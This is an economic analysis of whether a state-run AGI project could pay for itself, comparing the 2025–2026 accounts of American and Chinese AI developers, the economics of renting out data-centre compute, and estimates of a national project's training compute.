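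Competitive pressure led OpenAI to replace GPT-5 after four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, and OpenAI rushed to release GPT-5.2 in response. A state project that sold access to its models would face the same competitors unless the government restricted them.

### When a loss on one model is an investment in the next

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake, because a company can still use a model that loses money to attract customers, persuade investors and learn things it needs for a successor, which may earn far more. Obsolete makes a related argument against Zitron, who had long claimed that AI companies lose money on every customer. If he were right, growth would only bring bankruptcy sooner, but a company with a positive gross margin can eventually cover even very large fixed costs if it grows enough.

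OpenAI's development cost rose by a factor of 2.5 between 2024 and 2025, so it can't be treated as fixed. Growth helps only if gross profit rises faster than development spending for long enough.

Suppose that each generation of models earns three times the gross profit of the last and costs twice as much to develop, starting from GPT-5's 2 and 5:

| Generation | Gross profit, $ billion | Development cost, $ billion | Result | Running total |
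|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| Second | 6 | 10 | −4 | −7 |
| Third | 18 | 20 | −2 | −9 |
| Fourth | 54 | 40 | +14 | +5 |

Here someone has to invest $9 billion to cover the early losses, and the fourth generation repays it. If gross profit only doubled with each generation, as costs do, the losses would be $3 billion, $6 billion, $12 billion and $24 billion, and no later model would repay them.

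OpenAI's audited results look more like the first case. Gross profit rose from $1.05 billion in 2024, or 13% of development costs, to $5.57 billion in 2025, or 29%. Revenue has kept growing since then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion.

OpenAI's plans look more like the second. Early in 2026 it expected revenue of $30 billion that year and about $62 billion the next, and planned to spend $32 billion and then about $65 billion on training models. Revenue and training spending would both roughly double, and training would cost more than the company's revenue in both years. Any improvement would have to come from a better gross margin. OpenAI did not expect to stop burning cash until 2030.

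In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $3.3 billion a month. At the 39% gross margin it last reported, for the first quarter, it would earn $1.3 billion a month after the cost of serving customers, enough to repay GPT-5's development in about four months. But training at $32 billion a year costs $2.7 billion a month, so four months of it costs $10.7 billion and would take about eight months to earn back. OpenAI's position has improved since GPT-5 if price cuts have not reduced the margin, but a model would still have to stay at the front for eight months to repay that spending.

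Knowledge that carries over from one model to the next also helps, but its effect is limited. If half of the $5 billion spent on GPT-5 had in effect gone toward its successors, GPT-5 would still have needed five months to repay the other half, longer than it had. The successors would also have to earn back their half.

Investors also have to be willing to wait. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI had a larger operating loss than that in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Private investors have so far accepted it in the hope of owning part of a company worth over $1 trillion. A legislature asked to cover the same losses would want to know whether gross profit was growing faster than development spending, and the answer has changed from year to year.

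### Free users, marketing and the scale of development

Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter, compared with $13.5 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue was $7 billion higher and its costs were $6 billion lower. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. This doesn't affect the gap in losses, because a company that counts a partner's share as revenue also counts it as a cost.

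In October 2025, OpenAI kept about 70% of what paying users spent, after the cost of running models for them (Bergen, 2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*). That was better than Anthropic's margin on paying accounts, although Anthropic used its servers more efficiently overall. OpenAI's margin for the whole year was only 33%, mainly because most of its users paid nothing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving free users cost around $4 billion in 2025, almost half of OpenAI's inference spending, while PitchBook (2026) estimates $2.9 billion.

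OpenAI has about 900 million weekly users, some 50 million of them paying, so that cost comes to between $3 and $5 a year for each free user. OpenAI began showing free users advertisements in February 2026. By August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That is about a dollar per free user, and would have covered between a quarter and a third of what free users cost OpenAI in 2025.

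Dropping free users would not have made OpenAI profitable. Even if it had saved the $4 billion they cost and kept every paying customer, it would still have had an operating loss of about $17 billion in 2025. It would probably also have lost future customers, because many people start with the free version. By the third quarter of 2026, nearly 100 million people were paying, or 8.5% of weekly users.

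OpenAI's marketing spending grew even faster than its revenue, from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025. Marketing and administration together took $56 of every $100 in revenue. Anthropic spent about $30 of every $100 in revenue on sales staff, administration and everything else in the first half of 2026. But if OpenAI does record free users' computing as marketing, much of the $5.7 billion is the cost of serving free users, and blaming the loss on both marketing and free users would count that cost twice.

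Development contributed most to OpenAI's operating loss. OpenAI spent $147 on development for every $100 of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic spent about $60 in the first half of 2026. On OpenAI's revenue, that $87 difference comes to $11.4 billion, more than half of the operating loss. OpenAI's higher cost of serving users accounts for about another $5.5 billion, and marketing and administration for $3.4 billion.

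Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on development in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $19.4 billion, which is almost exactly what OpenAI spent in 2025. But Anthropic's customers were paying it two and a half times as much as OpenAI's had paid OpenAI. At that level of development spending, a state project with OpenAI's 2025 sales and other costs would have needed about $21 billion from its legislature for the year. With Anthropic's sales and other costs, it would have needed between $1 billion and $2 billion.

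## Chinese developers: selling cheaper models from behind the frontier

Few governments could spend $19 billion a year on development, as OpenAI did in 2025. Two Chinese companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, each spent about $300 million in the first half of 2026, roughly a thirtieth of what Anthropic spent in the same period. Their models are some months behind the best American ones. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish accounts, which give a fair idea of whether a cheaper project could cover its costs from sales.

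### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

The figures below come from two reports titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), one from Z.AI (Zhipu's English name) and one from MiniMax. Zhipu reports in yuan, converted here at 6.72 to the dollar. The operating loss is revenue minus the three costs shown. Some columns do not add up because of rounding.

| January–June, $ million | Zhipu 2025 | Zhipu 2026 | MiniMax 2025 | MiniMax 2026 |
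|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 28 | 142 | 30 | 117 |
| Cost of serving customers | 14 | 105 | 27 | 96 |
| Development cost | 237 | 317 | 124 | 297 |
| Selling and administration | 59 | 42 | 48 | 57 |
| Operating loss | −282 | −322 | −168 | −333 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26% | 12% | 18% |

Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan ($108 million) in 2025, a gross margin of 41% and an adjusted loss of $474 million, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026). MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of $79 million, a gross margin of 25% and an adjusted loss of $251 million. Its development cost that year was $253 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

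Zhipu and MiniMax both pass the first test, but not by much. In early 2026, Zhipu spent $74 of every $100 in sales on serving customers and MiniMax spent $82, while Anthropic spent about $15. Zhipu's margin had fallen to 26%, from 38% in the second half of 2025, and MiniMax's had fallen to 18%, from 34%. The second-half margins come from subtracting first-half results from full-year results.

Zhipu's overall margin fell mainly because it changed what it sells. It used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, at a margin of 59% in early 2025. A year later, 86.5% of its revenue came from selling access to its models, at a margin of 24.6%, up from roughly zero a year earlier. A state project selling access would be in the less profitable of these two businesses.

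Neither company comes close to passing the second test, on current development. For every $100 of revenue, Zhipu spent $223 on development and MiniMax $255, compared with OpenAI's $147 in 2025. Zhipu's figure was down from $835 a year earlier, and MiniMax's from $409. But the dollar gap between development cost and gross profit is still widening. Zhipu's gross profit grew by $23 million between the two half-years, while its development cost grew by $80 million. 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, concludes from this that Zhipu had yet to benefit from its larger scale. At MiniMax, gross profit grew by $17 million and development cost by $173 million.

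The third test adds the capital needed for the next generation of models. Both companies report little or no capital commitments, while Anthropic has promised its suppliers $895 billion. But they still depend on outside money to operate. Zhipu's bank loans tripled in six months to $331 million, which it says it borrowed for operational needs. In July, MiniMax raised about $2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, 17 times its revenue for the previous six months.

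The fourth test, on state support, hardly matters for companies that fail the second. The accounts also do not list sales to public bodies separately.

### Zhipu's sales since June

Zhipu's sales grew so fast over the summer that its half-year figures are already out of date. 虎嗅网 reports that annualised revenue from model access was $1.6 billion in August. That is about $133 million for the month, almost as much as Zhipu earned in the whole first half. *智谱2026上半年超去年全年营收，不及市场预期凸显竞争压力* (吕, 2026) reports a year-end target of $2.4 billion.

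At the first half's pace, Zhipu spends $718 million a year on development, selling and administration. With a margin of 24.6%, annual sales of $1.6 billion would leave $394 million to cover those costs, and sales of $2.4 billion would leave $590 million. Zhipu would need a margin of 45% to break even at the lower sales figure, or 30% at the higher.

It may already have such a margin. Zhipu says that its inference cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of 2026 and that its average price has roughly doubled. Together, these changes would have raised the 19% margin it earned on model access in 2025 to over 90%. The reported 24.6% is far lower, so either most of the change came after June or the 80% applies to only some of its computers. The accounts for the second half should show which. Zhipu mentions the saving in connection with a cluster of Chinese-made chips. At August's sales,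 even a modest part of the claimed saving would be enough for Zhipu to pass the second test if it stopped increasing its development budget, which grew by a third in a year.

### DeepSeek's theoretical profit of 545%

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that is not listed, is the best-known example of a cheap developer, partly because of some figures it published in March 2025. Over one day, it had compared the cost of running its V3 and R1 models with what customers would have paid if it had charged all of them its price for R1. The prices are in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, and the calculation is easy to repeat:

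| Tokens processed in one day | Billion | $ per million | Income, $ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Input already stored from earlier requests | 342 | 0.14 | 47,900 |
| Other input | 266 | 0.55 | 146,300 |
| Output | 168 | 2.19 | 367,900 |
| Total | 776 | | 562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total for daily income was $562,027. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that DeepSeek put the daily cost at $87,072, assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour, which implies about 1,800 chips running around the clock. The profit of $474,955 was 545% of the cost and 85% of income, the same gross margin as Anthropic's in early 2026.

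As DeepSeek said at the time, most of this income was hypothetical, because V3 cost customers much less than R1, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and its website and app were free. Its cost figure covered only the chips that answered requests, not research, training runs or staff.

Later reports indicate how much the omissions mattered. The theoretical income was $205 million a year, but The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* implies that customers paid DeepSeek only about $7 million in 2025, or 3% of the theoretical figure. If DeepSeek had served the same traffic every day of the year, the chips alone would have cost $32 million, so it may not even have passed the first test in 2025, when it lost 935 million yuan ($139 million).

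The claim about efficiency looks sound. According to 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), DeepSeek had a gross margin of 82.9% on model access sold to developers in the first seven months of 2026, close to the theoretical figure. Its gross margin on the whole business was 44.6%, probably because that includes the cost of free users. Revenue was only $71 million, so DeepSeek had just $32 million left to pay for research and everything else, and it made a net loss of $106 million.

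### DeepSeek's spending on chips

Over the same seven months, DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), 23 times its revenue, on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. Almost none of this can be in the reported loss, because the costs in its accounts, roughly revenue plus net loss, come to only 1.2 billion yuan. The remaining nine-tenths or so of the spending must be equipment or prepaid rent that DeepSeek will charge to later years. Spread over five years, that amount would add about $290 million a year to costs, twice what DeepSeek lost in 2025.

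Sales may grow enough to absorb this. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that annualised revenue doubled within a few months, partly because of a price rise in August. At the earlier margin of 44.6%, revenue of $1 billion would leave about $450 million a year after the cost of serving customers. DeepSeek's other costs had been about $240 million a year, and the new equipment would raise them to about $530 million. So DeepSeek could be close to passing the second test, and with the higher prices it may already pass.

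DeepSeek plainly fails the third. Its infrastructure spending was equivalent to $2.8 billion a year, nearly three times even the new level of revenue. Rising computing costs forced it to reconsider its long-standing resistance to outside capital, according to Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO as Apple Intelligence enters* (2026). It raised more than 50 billion yuan in June and another 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion) in October. State investors supplied 27% of the second round, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. Their share was about $4.3 billion, sixty times what customers had paid DeepSeek between January and July. The cheapest of the well-known developers therefore relies partly on the state, although the state receives shares in return.

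### Why downloadable models hold prices down

DeepSeek and Zhipu let anyone download their main models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. A company with suitable chips can then sell access to the same model. It pays for inference, as the developer does, but it has no development cost to recover.

Zhipu's accounts show how large that advantage is. In early 2026, its costs totaled $327 for every $100 of sales. A reseller that could run the model at the same cost as Zhipu would have spent about $74, so it could have charged a third of what Zhipu needed to break even on the same volume and still made money.

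Resellers may at first run a model less efficiently than its developer does. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures how fast chips run AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 ran poorly on AMD's chips just after its release. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster. A developer's efficiency advantage may therefore last only weeks.

DeepSeek's price rise suggests that the pressure has limits. On 17 August it more than quadrupled the peak-hours output price of its flagship V4-Pro, from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens, and its revenue went up. Chips are scarce in China, and resellers need them to undercut anyone. But the new price gives resellers more room to undercut DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's 82.9% margin applied to V4-Pro at the old price, a million output tokens cost it about $0.15. A reseller with ten times that cost could still sell well below $3.96.

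Developers are also starting to restrict what resellers may do. 吕 cites Morgan Stanley research that found licences for downloadable models tightening and the industry moving away from price wars. According to a headline carried with 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026), Amazon's cloud service now sells Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and shares the revenue with Zhipu based on usage.

A state would probably want to keep its weights secret for security reasons. That would stop others from reselling its model, but customers could still choose a free model of similar quality. The price of a given level of ability also keeps falling. Zhipu says its GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, outperforms GLM-5.2, which was only months old, at a tenth of the price. Zhipu's average price could double in the same period because it kept releasing better models, for which customers would pay more. 吕 expects developers without a clear lead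 to lose their pricing power. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, JPMorgan cut its valuation of Zhipu from 30 times sales to 20.

The prices below are for output. The prices for Kimi K3 and V4-Pro come from 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, and those for V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, come from 凤凰网.

| Model | $ per million output tokens |
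|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, closed) | 20.00 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak hours | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak hours | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 0.67 |

Even after its price rise, DeepSeek charges between a tenth and a fifth of what Anthropic charges for its best model. Customers may save slightly less than that, because models differ in how many tokens they use on the same task. Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese developer can charge nearly as much as an American one. Anthropic's prices are also falling, from the $25 it charged for the previous version, Claude Opus 5.

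### How much a smaller budget saves

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 31 times as much on development as Zhipu and had 115 times the revenue. Its margin was also higher, so its gross profit was about 370 times as large. Zhipu's smaller budget greatly reduced its costs, but it reduced the gross profit available to cover them by a much larger factor. The revenue gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was about 50 times Zhipu's in August.

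For a state, the size of the loss may be the more useful number. In the first half of the year, Zhipu and MiniMax each had operating losses at an annual rate of about $650 million. That is less than the $734 million that the US consumer finance bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and many governments could afford it. But they would be paying for a model that trails the frontier, and DeepSeek's $1.6 billion of infrastructure spending in seven months suggests that even staying a few months behind is becoming much more expensive.

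## Selling computing power instead of model access

A state project could also earn money by renting out its data centres, even if nobody wanted to buy access to its models. Leading AI companies are short of compute and will pay to use other people's. The government would need no researchers for this part of the business, but it would need far more capital at the start than Zhipu or MiniMax did, and it would have to earn that money back before its chips became obsolete.

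### What a gigawatt costs and earns

The owner of a data centre borrows money, puts up the building, installs the chips and leases them to a tenant, usually for several years at a fixed monthly fee. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power several hundred thousand AI chips.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. The example below uses $55 billion. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, expects to pay 7% to 7.5% interest on a new loan, so the example uses 7.25%. It assumes that the chips last five years, the length of the leases that Forlini reports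 for Anthropic's own data centres, and that everything else lasts twenty years.

If the owner repays in equal yearly instalments, each instalment is

cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. For the rent, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years, using 4.5 gigawatts. That comes to $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year.

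| One gigawatt | $ billion a year |
|---|---:|
| Chips and related equipment ($35 billion over 5 years) | 8.6 |
| Buildings, power and cooling ($20 billion over 20 years) | 1.9 |
| Electricity, repairs and staff (assumed) | 1.5 |
| Total cost | 12.0 |
| Rent | 13.3 |
| Surplus | 1.3 |

The owner makes a profit, but a small change in any of the assumptions removes it:

| Change | Surplus, $ billion a year |
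|---|---:|
| None | +1.3 |
| 15% of the capacity stands empty | −0.7 |
| Interest at 14.5% | −1.6 |
| Chips earn rent for only three years | −3.5 |

The useful life of the chips matters most, and it depends on how fast newer ones improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of its research, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, while its power capacity has doubled every ten. Together these rates imply that the largest sites get about 43% more computing from each unit of power every year. If that continued for five years, a new one-gigawatt data centre would provide about six times as much computing as one built today. Customers might still rent the old chips while compute was scarce, but at a much lower price.

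A five-year lease protects the owner from a fall in the price of compute, provided the tenant can pay for the full term. Without such a lease, the owner's income depends on future prices.

### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic

Elon Musk's SpaceX merged in February 2026 with his AI company xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Three months later, SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

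The deal began with Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. Its prospectus, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, described the rental as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips across both sites.

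The two companies then enlarged it several times. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that SpaceX published in June with those that Anthropic published in October:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End | May 2029 | during 2029 |
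| Earliest notice | after three months | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The October deal consists of two agreements, each with its own earliest date for giving notice. Anthropic expects to have the full capacity in December. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would stop paying under one agreement in early April 2027 and under the other at the end of May. From December until those dates, it would owe between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the fee is split between the agreements. So SpaceX can count on only a small part of the $120.5 billion.

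Musk wrote in May that the short term of SpaceX's rental to Anthropic "was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. That is probably true while compute is scarce. It would stop being true if the whole industry had built too much, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to leave or ask for a lower price. In early December, *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* (Shaw, 2026) linked SpaceX's 90-day rentals to price cuts and worries about a glut of chips.

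For now, SpaceX charges a very high rent. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $46,000 a year per chip. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and newer chips need more, perhaps 2 kilowatts. A gigawatt would therefore hold between 500,000 and 730,000 chips and earn $23 billion to $34 billion a year, roughly twice what OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle per gigawatt. At that rent, the gigawatt in the example would recover its entire cost, with interest, in two to three years. The comparison with Oracle's deal is rough, because the two deals cover different chips and OpenAI signed earlier, but it fits Anthropic's complaint that compute at short notice costs far more than long-term compute.

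SpaceX also rents computing power to developers other than Anthropic. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month until June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline gives the total in Singapore dollars (about US$30 billion). 董 reports in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单* that Google gets about 110,000 chips for this, and that from 2027 either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The price works out at about $100,000 per chip per year. Reflection AI, a much smaller American developer, pays $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026).

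### What the rent did for SpaceX's AI losses

SpaceX's AI business lost about twice its revenue in 2025, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. By the third quarter of 2026 it was making a small profit. The table combines Tunguz's figures with those in Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, and ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). SpaceX publishes its largest customer's share of revenue but doesn't name the customer in its quarterly reports. Bloomberg has identified it as Anthropic.

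| SpaceX's AI business, $ billion | 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| of which Anthropic | none | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Operating result | −6.4 | −1.3 | +0.4 |

Anthropic supplied about two thirds of the revenue in the third quarter. If SpaceX had left those chips idle and its costs had stayed the same, the AI business would have lost $4.6 billion. Rent from a competitor therefore paid for much of the work on Grok. This is the best evidence so far that a developer with few customers of its own can pass the second test (covering current development) by renting out its computers.

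EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) attributes the improvement not only to the new rental contracts but also to wider use of Grok and the purchase of Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers. The segment's revenue also includes $538 million from advertising, which a state project wouldn't have.

SpaceX is far from passing the third test, which also counts the capital needed for the next generation. Its AI business spent $16.4 billion on construction and equipment in the same quarter, more than twice its revenue. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the whole company planned to raise its capital expenditure from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth. Gerut cites analysts who expect SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

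The company expects the rent to justify this. It forecasts revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from 10 gigawatts of compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). If that is a yearly figure, each gigawatt would earn $30 billion to $50 billion a year, so today's scarcity prices would have to hold despite an enormous increase in supply. At Oracle's price, the same 10 gigawatts would earn $133 billion.

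### CoreWeave's debts

CoreWeave is a clearer test of the rental business because it doesn't also develop a model like Grok or build rockets. Dina reports that CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. It made an operating profit of $207 million but owed about four times that in interest, $846 million, and its net loss was $709 million.

Operating profit leaves out interest, so it is a poor guide to whether rent covers CoreWeave's costs. Out of every $100 in rent, the company had about $6 left after running costs, including depreciation on its chips, but owed lenders $23 in interest. Growth explains part of the shortfall, because CoreWeave has to borrow and build before new customers start paying. It had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September and expected capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year, nearly three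 times its revenue.

CoreWeave has not run short of tenants. Customers have signed contracts for another $132.5 billion of compute, about ten years of sales at the 2026 rate. These contracts also make borrowing cheaper. The new loan, which is secured on them, has an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about twice as much. The gigawatt in the example loses money at that higher rate, and CoreWeave's finance chief said the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Tenants are also due to pay about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. A state project could ask its tenants for the same and would then need to borrow less.

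Shares in companies that rent out compute fell in October 2026. CoreWeave's steadied only after it reported strong earnings and raised its forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). The research firm Gartner forecasts that more than 80% of these companies will lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes. Gartner also estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion by then and that AI will bring in at most $3.6 trillion. If Gartner is right, a government might do better to wait and buy data centres cheaply from owners that have failed.

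### The largest cloud companies are borrowing too

CoreWeave is young and indebted, but the established cloud companies are also running short of their own money to build data centres. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies have very profitable businesses in advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. If they can't pay for new AI data centres from their earnings, a state project whose only income is from renting out computing power is unlikely to.

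The data centres may still be profitable. A company that builds much more each year than the year before will usually spend more than it takes in, even if every building eventually pays for itself. Lenders have been willing to cover the difference, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

The Bank of England has been more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that companies would raise about half of it externally, mostly by borrowing. The Bank warned that as AI companies become more closely tied to credit markets and to each other, a fall in their share prices could cause losses for lenders. SpaceX's contract with Reflection AI is a small example of the ties between companies.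 Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which uses its money to rent chips that SpaceX bought from Nvidia.

A government that rented computing power to the same few companies would share their risk. The companies would be most likely to stop renting when tax revenue was falling and the legislature had the least money to spare.

### State-backed sellers in the Gulf

Two Gulf states have already gone into this business. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 to build data centres and develop Arabic models. G42, in Abu Dhabi, has both state and private owners, including the state investment company Mubadala and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Its chairman is the Emirati national security adviser.

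Their main tenants are American. In November 2025 xAI agreed to use a 500-megawatt data centre that Humain would build. G42 is building a one-gigawatt site, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Both companies also need American permission to buy the chips, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each. At the rents SpaceX gets from Anthropic and Google, that many chips would earn between $1.6 billion and $3.5 billion a year.

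The announcements of these projects give capacities and investments but no rental income. Humain and G42 have shown that a state can raise the capital and attract leading developers as tenants, but not yet that it can earn the capital back. Their goal is also easier than that of a state AGI project, since a country that mainly wants an AI industry on its own soil can let foreign companies use most of the chips.

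### Compute that is rented out cannot train the project's own models

Renting out chips would be a serious drawback for a state AGI project, because it needs them for its own research. In the example, the owner has to rent out 90% of the gigawatt to cover the cost of the whole, which leaves only 10% for training. At the rents Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June, renting out between 36% and 52% would be enough. But the project would also have to pay its researchers, and those rents may not last.

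SpaceX first rented out the data centre that it found hardest to use for training, and kept the newer one for Grok 5. It says in its prospectus that it can train its own models and serve customers at the same time (quoted in Willison, 2026). A state could sensibly do the same, training on its newest chips and renting them out when the next ones arrive. It would earn less than if it rented the chips out new, because they would already have lost much of their value.

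The arrangement also became harder to keep to as the contracts grew. SpaceX aims to have more than a million chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, on top of the 220,000 at Colossus 1. If Anthropic pays between its June price and Google's price for the extra chips it ordered by October, it will have between 550,000 and 800,000 chips, and Google will have another 110,000. Together they would use between half and three quarters of SpaceX's chips. 董 reports that xAI has lost important staff and had research setbacks, so SpaceX may be renting out so much computing power partly because its own laboratory cannot make good use of it.

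A project that leases out its computers has to choose between borrowing cheaply and being able to use them itself. SpaceX can take its chips back for a large training run with 90 days' notice, which may be why it asked for that term, but such a short lease is poor security for a loan. CoreWeave can borrow at half the rate of its unsecured bonds because its tenants have committed for years, and the tenants control the chips for that time. A government could avoid part of this choice by borrowing on its own credit, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that the tenants leave.

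A project with a popular model would have little reason to rent out chips. Anthropic earned almost $7 in sales for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, while the gigawatt in the example earns $1.11 in rent for each dollar of cost. Much of Anthropic's margin has to pay for developing the next model, but that money is spent whether the chips serve its own customers or someone else's. Renting therefore mainly suits a project whose models sell badly or whose government will not let it sell them.

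Renting out chips also poses a political difficulty under one proposal for a centralised project, in which the government would take up so much compute that nobody else could carry out large training runs. Renting those chips to Anthropic or Google would defeat that purpose. The government could restrict tenants to running finished models, but it would need some way to check that they complied, and tenants would probably pay less for chips with that restriction.

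Even a project with no such aim would depend on rent from its tenants. If it took back a gigawatt for a year of training, it would give up $13.3 billion in rent and still owe the $12 billion that the gigawatt costs. It would have to ask the legislature for that money.

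## What a national project would cost

A national project would need many gigawatts of data centres. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated the project's possible size from what the United States spent on earlier national projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP during the Apollo moon programme, or $244 billion a year. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already drawn the comparison in November 2024, when it made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation to Congress.

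Epoch AI's study assumes that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI chips and keeps political support for it, and that spending stays at Apollo's peak share for three years. The study neither predicts nor recommends such a project. The $244 billion a year is therefore a guess at what a determined country might pay, not an estimate of what AGI would cost.

### From money to training compute

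Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Berg and Ho worked this out by multiplying six numbers:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---:|
| Three years at $244 billion, in first-year chip prices | $974 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | 80% |
| Operations per second for each dollar of chips | 22 billion |
| Length of the run (100 days) | 8.64 million seconds |
| Share of the chips' capacity in use | 40% |
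| Gain from using less precise numbers | × 2 |
| Operations in the run | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

The first number is larger than three times $244 billion because the study projects that chips will become 30% better value each year, so money spent later buys more.

A second method gave a larger estimate. It was based on one project getting all the chips Nvidia was projected to sell to American customers, at about $230 billion a year. The project would have the computing power of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The study's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 400 times the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶.

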